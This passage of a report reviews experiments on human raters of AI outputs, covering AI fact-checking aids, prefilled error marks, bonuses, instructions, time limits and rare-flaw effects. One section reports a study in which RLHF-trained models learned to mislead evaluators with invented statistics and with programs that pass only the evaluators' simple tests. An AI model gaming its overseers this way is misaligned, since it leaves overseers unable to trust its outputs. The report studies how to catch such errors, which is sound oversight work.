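| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
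| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Workers who accepted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected one had most often noticed a contradiction. For example, ChatGPT called the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York false, even though its explanation confirmed both facts. A wrong explanation without such an obvious contradiction would be harder to catch.

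Showing the paragraphs next to the explanation didn't solve the problem. Workers spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs, but when ChatGPT was wrong they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for workers who saw the paragraphs alone. With only 16 workers per group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but Jain and colleagues also found that raters did worse on items the AI got wrong when they saw a verdict along with the evidence.

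Showing workers arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but also made the tool less useful when it was right. ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim, and workers had to guess which side to believe. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the debate didn't help significantly when the assistant was right or hurt significantly when it was wrong. A better debate might have helped more, since this one had twice as much text as any other version and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

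### When a verdict is worth showing

Whether verdicts or evidence give higher accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. Let $a$ be the share of items on which its verdict is right. With the figures from Jain and colleagues, raters who see the reasoning and verdict are more accurate than those who see only search results and quotes when

$$0.86a + 0.45(1-a) > 0.793a + 0.64(1-a)$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 74%. The same calculation for explanations and paragraphs in the study by Si and colleagues gives 70%. Their AI model was right 78% of the time, and the explanations did indeed come out slightly ahead. Jain and colleagues' assistant was right on only 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, which favoured the quotes.

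These thresholds are rough, because people might trust a more accurate assistant more. It is also unclear what raters add if the assistant is usually right. When Jain and colleagues had people rate all 1,918 sentences, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but worse than the assistant alone.

If an organiser hires people to catch errors that an AI rater misses, the relevant figure is their accuracy on the items the AI rater gets wrong. In both studies, people who saw evidence without a verdict were about 19 points more accurate on those items than people who saw a verdict with an explanation. Hiding the verdict therefore makes sense for this purpose, even if it lowers average accuracy.

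### The tool stopped helping practised raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated some of the experiments and let everyone from the earlier rounds take part again. Unaided raters were now 82.7% accurate across all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were 74.1% accurate, up from 67.3% when the researchers compared the ten versions of the screen.

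The quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotes would help them less, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but the people who returned may also have been better raters from the start.

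A single trial with new recruits can show a benefit that disappears after a few weeks of work. An organiser who keeps the tool could check for this by having a small random group continue without it and comparing the two groups on gold items from time to time.

### Sending only uncertain items to people

An organiser can also use the confidence score to decide which items people rate. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI rater's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote of human raters for the remaining 280 sentences. This method was 89.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone. When the human raters had the quotes, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

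The quotes probably don't account for the whole two-point difference. The unaided votes came from the first round, while the votes with quotes came from a later round that was open to people with practice and collected more votes per sentence. Among practised raters, combined accuracy was 90.5% with the quotes and 90.3% without them. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which tends to make routing look more beneficial than it would be on new sentences.

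Routing also leaves most sentences unchecked. The published figures imply that the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. Overall accuracy of 91.3% leaves about 167 errors, so roughly three quarters of them are among the sentences where the AI rater was confident. Better raters or tools for the 280 uncertain sentences cannot fix those errors. The organiser would also have to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts, at least to estimate how many are wrong.

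Routing works only if low confidence indicates likely errors. It largely did here, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI rater's on sentences where the AI rater had low confidence. If an AI rater were confidently wrong about a certain kind of claim, routing would not send those errors to human raters.

### Error marks that a tool fills in first

Some tools go further and complete part of the rating before the rater begins. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using Error Span Annotation, in which raters highlight errors and then score the translation. The protocol's developers had earlier found it 32% faster than MQM, with higher agreement (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024). In the new version, a tool based on GPT-4 highlighted possible errors in advance, and professional translators could remove, change or add marks before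 giving their own score. The researchers set the tool to highlight too much rather than too little, since removing a wrong mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because there were more marks, many of which the tool had supplied. The number of marks per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63, while time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

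The correlation between two raters' 0-to-100 scores increased from 0.376 to 0.533. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the error marks instead, it increased from 0.327 to 0.671. They attribute the second increase to the shared marks, since two raters who leave the same mark in place agree without either having found the error. Raters chose the 0-to-100 scores themselves, but after seeing the same highlights, so the first increase isn't independent evidence of accuracy either.

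Prefilled marks might lead raters to overlook errors that the tool missed. To test this, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Raters with prefilled marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. In this test, the tool did not stop raters from looking for other errors and may have encouraged them to mark more.

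However, the raters' scores showed the opposite. They scored the damaged translation lower than the original 86% of the time without prefilled marks, but only 76% of the time with them. Nonsense is also easy to notice. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would be a harder test, because raters would have to compare it with the source, which people are tempted to skip when marks are prefilled.

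The evidence on ordinary errors is indirect. The tool marked nothing in 23.8% of segments, and raters added no marks to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the tool rarely misses errors, but raters could also have added nothing because they assumed that an unmarked translation was fine. An independent check of these segments could show whether the tool missed errors in them.

The researchers also suggest not showing these segments to raters. This would save almost 25% of the budget and change the order of only one pair of the 13 systems. That may be acceptable for ranking systems but not for finding every error, since raters added marks to the other 12% of these segments.

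It is also unclear whether the many extra marks were right. Either raters without the tool missed most of the errors, or raters with it accepted many marks that weren't errors. Scores given with prefilled marks correlated better with a separate set of expert ratings than ordinary scores did, which suggests that the tool improved the ratings. But raters with prefilled marks ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did the tool, which was itself based on GPT-4. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method favours systems built on the same model as the tool, and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

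## Experiments with an answer key: pay, instructions and time limits

Pay, instructions and time limits mostly change how carefully raters use the evidence they already have, whereas a fact-checking tool gives them new evidence. In experiments with known answers, bonuses for accuracy helped people find more flaws, but only on tasks where looking more carefully could reveal them. In the one experiment that crossed instructions with a bonus, precise instructions raised accuracy much more than the bonus did.

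### Higher pay and bonuses for quality

Mason and Watts (2009) tested higher pay on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, their tasks included ordering images and finding words in a jumble of letters, both easy to score. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks, but did them no better. Mason and Watts suggested that people judge what the work is worth by the pay offered, so those who got more did not feel overpaid and had no reason to try harder.

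In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that money did improve work on a proofreading task. They inserted 20 typos into articles of 500 to 700 words and paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 to find and correct them. They also promised some workers a $1 bonus, either unconditionally or for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found.

The researchers also varied how certain workers could be of getting the $0.50. On Mechanical Turk, an organiser can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Half of the 1,000 workers heard nothing about this, as is usual on the site. The other half heard that finding a single typo was enough to get paid. The table shows how many more or fewer typos people found, on average, than workers with the usual terms and no bonus.

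| | Usual terms | Payment guaranteed for one typo |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | (baseline) | −1.5 |
| $1 bonus for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 bonus for finding 75% | +1.3 | not significantly different from usual terms |

Finding 1.3 more typos raises the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. The conditional bonus achieved this at an average cost of $0.97 per worker, because fewer than half of the workers earned it. The unconditional bonus cost $1.50. Workers who were sure of getting $1.50 found about as many typos as those offered $0.50 whose work could still be rejected. Ho and colleagues conclude that even a flat fee works partly as a reward for quality, because workers fear rejection. That fear may also explain Mason and Watts's result, since workers could have learned from the instructions how much work was enough.

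The evidence for each comparison is modest. The p-values for the two bonuses were 0.042 and 0.036 in one-sided tests. However, a second experiment found a similar gain of 1.2 typos for the same conditional bonus.

### The size of the bonus and the threshold for earning it

The second experiment also varied the size of the bonus. A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect. From $0 to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, though the gains diminished as the bonus grew. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why two earlier studies found no benefit from bonuses. One offered only $0.03 on top of $0.30. The other compared bonuses of 4 to 32 times the base pay but had no group without a bonus.

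Workers offered a bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found did about as well as those who had to find 75%. Those who had to find 100% did not do significantly better than workers offered no bonus, perhaps because some thought the target was hopeless and gave up.

Most surprisingly, workers who had to find at least five typos found 1.9 fewer than the 25% group, although the article contained 20 typos and the two targets were nearly the same. They did not stop reading earlier, so they either read less carefully or left out typos they had noticed. Workers in the 25% group didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed higher to be safe. An organiser who tells raters to "find three errors in each answer" might likewise get only three errors from answers that contain ten.

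A simple model explains most of these results. Suppose a worker chooses between careful and careless work. Let $p$ be the base pay, $b$ the bonus, and $c$ the cost of the worker's time and trouble. The worker chooses careful work when

$$p\,\Delta P_{\text{base}} + b\,\Delta P_{\text{bonus}} > \Delta c$$

Here $\Delta P_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta P_{\text{bonus}}$ are how much the worker thinks careful work improves the chance of getting each payment, and $\Delta c$ is how much more careful work costs the worker. Guaranteeing the base pay makes $\Delta P_{\text{base}}$ zero. A bonus threshold that careless work meets, or that careful work will probably miss, makes $\Delta P_{\text{bonus}}$ small.

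Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that workers found and based the bonus only on those, so workers had little reason not to report a word they were unsure about. This matters less for spelling, where a dictionary settles most doubts, than for judgments such as whether a medical answer is misleading. For those judgments, a bonus based only on detected flaws would also encourage false alarms.

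Their next experiment scored both kinds of error. Workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical or different. Half the pairs were identical, and half had small differences. Workers who could earn a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did better than those who received the extra $1 regardless of their score, and both groups did better than workers who received only the base pay. Calling every pair different would have scored only 50%, so the bonus probably improved people's ability to see the differences.

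### When effort can improve the result

The same $1 bonus did not significantly improve transcriptions of handwriting or of speech with heavy accents. Ho and colleagues argue that a bonus works only if a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. As a rough test, they checked whether workers who were not offered a bonus did better when they spent longer on the task.

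| Task | Extra time and quality | Accuracy without a bonus | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 0.42 more typos per minute | | 1.2 to 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | | Significant improvement |
| Handwriting | No significant link | 95.2% | No significant effect |
| Accented speech | No significant link | 75.4% | No significant effect |

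The two failures probably have different causes. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, so there was little left to improve. The recordings left plenty of room for improvement, but workers seem to have reached the limit of what they could understand. Of 97 spoken words, workers with one version of the bonus did better on 52 and workers without a bonus did better on 44, close to what chance would produce.

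Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at a flat rate and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus. The pilot is cheap but can mislead. Conscientious people may take longer and find more, even if making a careless person take longer would not help. Conversely, people who struggle with an accent may replay a recording several times and still get it wrong, which could hide a real benefit of effort. Four tasks are also too few to show how well the pilot predicts the effect of a bonus.

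### Flaws that effort alone cannot reveal

Many errors in AI outputs are more like the accented recordings than the typos. For example, the chatbot's hidden flaws include citations to real papers that don't support its claims. A rater who sees only the answer can't learn what a cited paper says by rereading the answer. In the model, no practical amount of care would improve the result, so the bonus is wasted on these flaws.

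A bonus may still look successful even if it doesn't help raters find hidden flaws. Suppose it raises each rater's detection of obvious flaws from 80% to 95%, while detection of hidden ones stays at 0.5%. If half of the flaws are hidden, overall detection rises from about 40% to 48%. In a pilot, slower raters would also do better, because they would catch more of the obvious flaws. The organiser would have to plot time against detection separately for each kind of flaw to see that raters almost never find the hidden ones.

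Whether effort helps depends on the rest of the protocol. If raters can open the cited paper, they can check the citation in a few minutes, and a bonus can give them a reason to do so. Extra pay and access to evidence therefore probably work better together than either alone. Even with both, a misleading tool can hinder raters, as Jain and colleagues found when they offered double pay for accuracy.

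How the organiser decides who has earned the bonus also matters. Ho and colleagues told workers that their work would be compared with other workers' work. This is harmless for typos, because a large group finds nearly all of them. But the group finds almost no hidden flaws, so a rater who catches one gets no credit for it. A bonus for matching the majority would be worse, because that rater would lose money. Such schemes can have a strong effect. Ho and colleagues report that an earlier study tried four kinds of performance pay, and only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference.

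### Paying for items that need different amounts of work

One AI answer may contain many more factual claims than another. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied a similar problem with photographs. Mechanical Turk workers had to draw a box around every face in 140 images, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The score for each face is the area shared by the worker's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A missed face scores zero, so the result reflects both misses and careless drawing, but not boxes drawn around things that aren't faces.

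The standard scheme paid $0.16 for images with up to 7 faces and $0.44 for those with more. Both the scores and the share of faces found fell as the number of faces rose. Poor pay for the crowded images doesn't fully explain this, because pay rose from 2.3 cents per face on an image with seven faces to 5.5 cents on one with eight, yet the researchers describe the decline as consistent.

They then tried several common remedies, including two payment schemes and "visible gold", in which about one image in five was a gold item. After submitting a gold item, the worker saw the correct boxes, the faces they had missed and a score for each box.

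| Protocol | Average score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 73.7 | 183 |
| $0.04 per face, set in advance | 69.1 | 227 |
| $0.04 in advance, then a bonus per correct face | 59.5 | 243 |
| Visible gold with a warning | 75.5 | 168 |
| Visible gold with a bonus | 74.7 | 194 |
| Visible gold, redesigned | 79.3 | 168 |

Both schemes that matched pay to effort led to worse work than the standard scheme. The researchers suspect that workers didn't trust the organiser to pay the later bonus, since almost all of their pay depended on it. In terms of the model, the promised money was large but workers may have thought they were unlikely to get it. When the organiser set the pay per face in advance, workers could see which images paid most and did those first, though it isn't clear why this lowered quality.

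Visible gold helped slightly, with no significant difference between threatening low scorers with exclusion from future tasks and paying high scorers a bonus. The redesigned version helped more, mainly on images with many faces. It displayed workers' running scores, offered tiered bonuses, gave struggling workers more gold items, and blocked anyone with a low average who failed three in a row.

All of these changed at once, so the effect of each one is unknown. Blocking people could have raised the average without anyone improving, and many workers in the other visible gold groups left after a few images. The standard group also had only 24 workers, who could each do as many images as they liked, so a few prolific people could account for much of the difference between two groups. The significance tests appear to treat every submission as independent, which makes the results look more certain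 than they are.

The decline in quality is still a reason for organisers to include long answers as well as short ones among the gold items, because raters are more likely to miss a flaw in an answer with many claims.

### Precise instructions and a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions and pay together. They recruited 307 people to judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Half of the entrances were barrier-free.

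One group received what lawyers call a standard, a general principle that leaves the details to whoever applies it. The standard required entrances to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person". A second group received rules that banned steps, allowed a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm, and required ramps to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. A third group received incomplete rules, which left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail requirement.

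Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right. The paper gives £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, which would make the bonus two-thirds of the base pay. But the instructions to participants gave £4.50 as an hourly rate. Labelling took less than five minutes, so on that reading the bonus was several times the base pay.

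The table shows the share of images people labelled correctly. Laux and colleagues report the row and column averages and the figure for rules with a bonus. The other cells, marked "about", are estimates from these averages and from the percentage differences in the paper.

| | No bonus | Bonus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 84.5% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | about 76% | about 78% | 76.8% |
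| Standard | about 74% | about 76% | 74.9% |
| Average | 78.2% | 80.1% | |

Rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the standard, and the bonus raised it by about 2. People took 2.95 seconds per image with the rules and 2.56 with the standard. They took 3.14 seconds with the bonus and 2.47 without it. The slowest group, with rules and a bonus, took 3.4 seconds. The times for the other five groups can't be estimated reliably because the published figures contradict each other. The fastest group's reported time is about 2.6 seconds, which is longer than the 2.47-second average for everyone without a bonus.

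Dividing time by accuracy gives the labour needed for each correct label. This is about 3.4 seconds with either the rules or the standard, so the rules add almost no labour once someone has written them. The bonus raises the labour per correct label from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds, and the bonus itself is a further cost.

The rules also reduced both misses and false alarms. People detected 60% of entrances with barriers when using the standard and 76% when using the rules. The overall accuracies imply that the false alarm rate fell from about 10% to 5%. Sensitivity ($d'$) therefore rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.4, so people were not simply flagging more entrances.

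### Better judgment or a shared definition

However, one of the researchers had created the answer key by applying the same rules. For example, someone following the standard could reasonably decide that a wheelchair user can use a gentle ramp with no handrail unaided, but the key counts that as an error. Part of the improvement therefore comes from telling people how the researchers defined a barrier.

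The results for the incomplete rules support this reading. Those rules were more detailed than the standard but lacked the precise points about handrails and doorsteps, and they raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Laux and colleagues reply that people given the full rules still made mistakes, and that everyone should apply the same definition of accessibility, which they had based on German building guidance. The need for a shared definition is a good reason to write rules. But the researchers would need an independent key, such as verdicts from wheelchair users who had visited the entrances, to find out whether the rules help people recognise real barriers.

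This may help explain why the bonus had only a small effect. Someone who labelled 75% of images correctly had a 53% chance of earning it, compared with 82% for someone who labelled 85% correctly. Those ten extra points of accuracy raised the expected bonus by almost 90p, so people had a reason to try harder. But people who had never heard of the handrail rule could not discover it by looking at the images for longer. Those who took more time were more accurate only when they had the full rules. By telling people what to look for, the full rules may have allowed extra effort to improve accuracy.

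The study provides only weak evidence that a bonus works better with precise instructions. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only under the full rules, but the estimated gain there (about 2.2 points) was hardly larger than under the standard (about 1.6), and the study is too small to confirm a difference.

Vague instructions can also leave people unaware of their mistakes. With the standard, people reported trouble with 18 images on average but got 25 wrong, while with the rules they reported trouble with 14 and got 14 wrong. The images they reported were not necessarily the ones they got wrong, but checking only the items that raters mark as uncertain would probably miss many errors made under the standard.

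### What a time limit could cost

A time limit restricts effort, so it should do the most harm on tasks where extra effort helps. Workers in the experiments by Ho and colleagues found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent. If the time itself caused this, workers given three fewer minutes would find about 1.3 fewer typos, which would cancel the effect of the $1 bonus. The same cut might do little harm to the transcriptions. But people who choose to work quickly may differ from people who have to, so only an experiment that assigns limits at random can measure the effect of a limit.

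A time limit could also change which flaws raters miss. Suppose reading an answer takes one minute and checking its citation takes another four. Under a three-minute limit, raters could still find obvious errors but would not have time to check the citation. As in the earlier worked example, agreement might rise while detection fell. The limit also has to suit the unit that raters judge. Physicians needed almost twice as long to rate answers sentence by sentence, so a limit designed for whole answers would be too short.

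Paying per article can limit a worker's time even when the organiser sets no explicit time limit. Ho and colleagues set the pay at $0.50 per article with an hourly rate of $6 in mind, and a worker who wants to earn that rate has five minutes per article.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training an AI model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Their raters were well paid and short of time. The models were small ones from 2023, far weaker than today's, but the design is still useful because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong.

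In the first task, 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge an AI model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit. In the second task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The answer key for this task came from running an average of 34 tests per problem.

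Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. For judgments about programs, their pay also depended on how confident they said they were.

| Stated confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 |

This scheme rewards overstating confidence. Someone who is only 50% sure would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by reporting 50%. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the 50% option and warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability. The scheme also paid the same for spotting a bad program as for approving a good one, although many organisers would consider a missed bug much more serious than a false alarm.

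The researchers then compared outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. For the passages, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

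After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The next table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval of a wrong output, which Wen and colleagues call a false positive, is a miss in this report's terms.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
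|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the passages, evaluators judged these wrong answers slightly better than chance before the model was trained and much worse than chance afterward. They didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes per passage both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

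Training seems to have replaced obvious flaws with hidden ones. The untrained model's arguments often contradicted themselves, while the trained model's were more consistent but sometimes included invented statistics. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, and they were also harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

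Evaluators became worse at detecting both wrong passage answers and wrong programs, but agreement between them would not have revealed this. If evaluators judged independently and each wrong output were equally convincing, two of them would have agreed on about 50% of the wrong passage answers before training on general preferences and 58% after it. For the wrong programs, agreement would have fallen from 58% to 50%.

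Wen and colleagues changed the model and kept the time limit fixed, so their results cannot show how much time pressure contributed. It may well have mattered for the passages, which are about 5,000 tokens long (somewhat under 4,000 words) and take roughly a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators with three minutes had to skim, and would have depended heavily on whichever evidence the model quoted.

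More time might not have been enough, though. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet training on those judgments still produced more convincing wrong answers. An evaluator with an extra hour could also keep writing simple tests that a faulty program passes. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers could randomly assign evaluators a limit of three minutes or half an hour and have both groups check outputs from both models. If the longer limit reduced the gap in detection between the models, time pressure would explain at least part of that gap.

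## A field experiment: how the share of flawed items changes what raters miss

When flawed items are rare, raters are more likely to pass any given item, so they miss a larger share of the flaws. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2026, researchers studied it on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images, and found that an organiser can reduce misses by changing the mix of gold items or by adjusting the ratings afterwards.

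### Rare targets in visual search

Radiologists first raised the concern that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and his co-authors with bringing it into research on visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

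Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into the normal work of a hospital's breast cancer screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. According to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later review. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because a test session differs from a working day in other ways, such as interruptions.

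A stricter threshold for saying "yes" causes only part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get into the habit of answering "no" and do so too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of images and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. Telling raters to be more suspicious would do little to prevent misses caused by inattention.

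### When more voters miss more

The 2026 paper begins by reanalysing data from Trueblood and colleagues (2021), who had students judge whether images of white blood cells showed a "blast" cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. The students knew what share of the images in each block showed blasts but got no feedback on their answers.

When 10% of the images were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The researchers simulated small crowds by drawing up to seven judgments per image at random and taking the majority. In most conditions, larger crowds had lower miss and false alarm rates. But the miss rate rose with crowd size when 10% of the images were blasts, and the false alarm rate rose with crowd size when 90% were.

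This is the majority-vote problem from the theory section, since a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give. The amplification may be slight. If all blasts were equally hard to recognise and the students erred independently, a vote of seven would miss about 52.4% of them, compared with 51.1% for one student. The organiser loses more by paying for seven ratings and catching no more blasts than with one.

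Some blasts are harder to identify than others, so an average miss rate above 50% is a warning sign but doesn't guarantee that a vote will make things worse.

### Feedback teaches raters what to expect

The researchers told the students the prevalence, but most raters have to infer it from feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on similar images. In each block, half of the first 120 images showed blasts, and then the share dropped to 20% without warning. Everyone did one block with feedback after each answer and one without.

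With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rare, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Sensitivity ($d'$) stayed about the same in nearly every comparison, so people had not become worse at telling the cells apart.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance their misses and false alarms. Consider a rater who misses 25% of blasts and wrongly flags 25% of the other cells. When half of the images are blasts, the rater makes equal numbers of both errors. At 20% prevalence, the same rater makes four false alarms for every miss, so most of the feedback on errors is about false alarms.

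Raters may bring their threshold for flagging an item with them from an earlier project. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 DiagnosUs users distinguished skin cancers from harmless moles in blocks of 80 images. After a block with feedback and 20% cancers, people were stricter about calling an image cancer in their next block, and after one with feedback and 50% cancers they were more lenient. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference.

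Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people judged whether research proposals were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people called more of the borderline ones unethical. This broadening is less consistent than the prevalence effect and seems to occur only when the category has unclear boundaries. "Misleading answer" is such a category, so raters who never get feedback might flag too many answers when flaws are rare.

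If feedback sets the threshold, an organiser should be able to choose the threshold by changing the feedback. There was already a hint of this in laboratory work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven manipulations that Wolfe and others tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Adding known positives isn't always the best use of raters' time, though, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

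### The experiment on DiagnosUs

The second study in the 2026 paper tested this with 290 DiagnosUs users, randomly divided into four groups. Everyone had the same set of images to label, made up of 150 blasts and 600 other cells, so 20% were blasts. One third of the images each person saw were gold items, for which users saw the right answer after responding. The gold items were 20% blasts for two groups and 50% blasts for the other two.

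At each prevalence, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. The twelve best performers on the gold items in each contest won prizes of $1 to $30. The slider groups were judged by a quadratic score, which people maximize on average by reporting what they really believe. This incentive is weaker in a contest, because someone who needs to overtake others may gain by exaggerating their confidence.

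When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals in both groups missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. A probability above 50% counted as a "yes". When half of the gold items were blasts and the images to be labelled were the same, individuals missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, which brought the two error rates much closer together.

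The experiment can't isolate feedback as the cause. Balanced gold items also raised the share of blasts among all the images a person saw from 20% to 30%. They changed the incentives too, because always answering "no" would be right on 50% of the balanced gold items, compared with 80% in the other version. Someone who rated 200 images also got feedback on about 33 blasts instead of 13, and so had more chances to learn what a blast looks like. Feedback is still the most likely explanation, because rarity alone hardly moved the threshold in the earlier experiments. The effect would probably be smaller if far fewer than one in three images were gold items.

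### Turning probabilities into better labels

Probability answers can be corrected afterwards. If a rater's "30%" images turn out to be blasts half of the time, the organiser can replace 30% with 50%. The researchers did this with a formula that has two adjustable parameters:

$$L(p^*) = \beta + \alpha\,L(p), \qquad \text{where } L(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $p^*$ is the corrected one. The function $L$ converts a probability to log odds, which are zero at 50%. An $\alpha$ above 1 pushes answers away from 50%, which corrects for people who are too timid, and a positive $\beta$ moves every answer towards "blast". The researchers estimated both parameters from the gold items, where they knew the right answers.

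The researchers first corrected each person separately. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, this raised the share of blasts that individuals missed to about 60% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. They suggest that individual corrections can overshoot, partly because each person sees only a modest number of gold items.

But accurate probabilities would produce much the same result. When only one cell in five is a blast, an ambiguous cell probably isn't one, so a well-calibrated rater will often give a real blast a probability below 50%. At 20% prevalence, raters with the sensitivity seen here ($d'$ of about 1.5) would get the most answers right with a threshold that misses 58% of the blasts and wrongly flags 5% of the other cells. If misses matter more than false alarms, it is therefore better to keep the accurate probabilities and set the threshold for flagging images well below 50%.

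The researchers next averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image. The crowd still missed about 55% of the blasts, and adding people didn't help. The averages were far too low. About 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

Averaging doesn't account for several people having found evidence independently. Suppose a typical cell has a 20% chance of being a blast, and three people each put a particular cell at 36%. The average of their answers is 36%. However, each has seen something that raises the odds by a factor of 2.25. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 2.25³, or 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of 74%.

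A second correction, applied to the crowd's averages, fixed this problem. For illustration, $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3.4$ would turn an average of 36% into 75% and an average of 10% into 0.5%. After the researchers fitted the correction to the gold items, the crowd's miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Larger crowds now missed fewer blasts than smaller ones.

The majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, or 42 of 150. The corrected probabilities missed about 14 and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 600 cells, which is an excellent tradeoff for most purposes.

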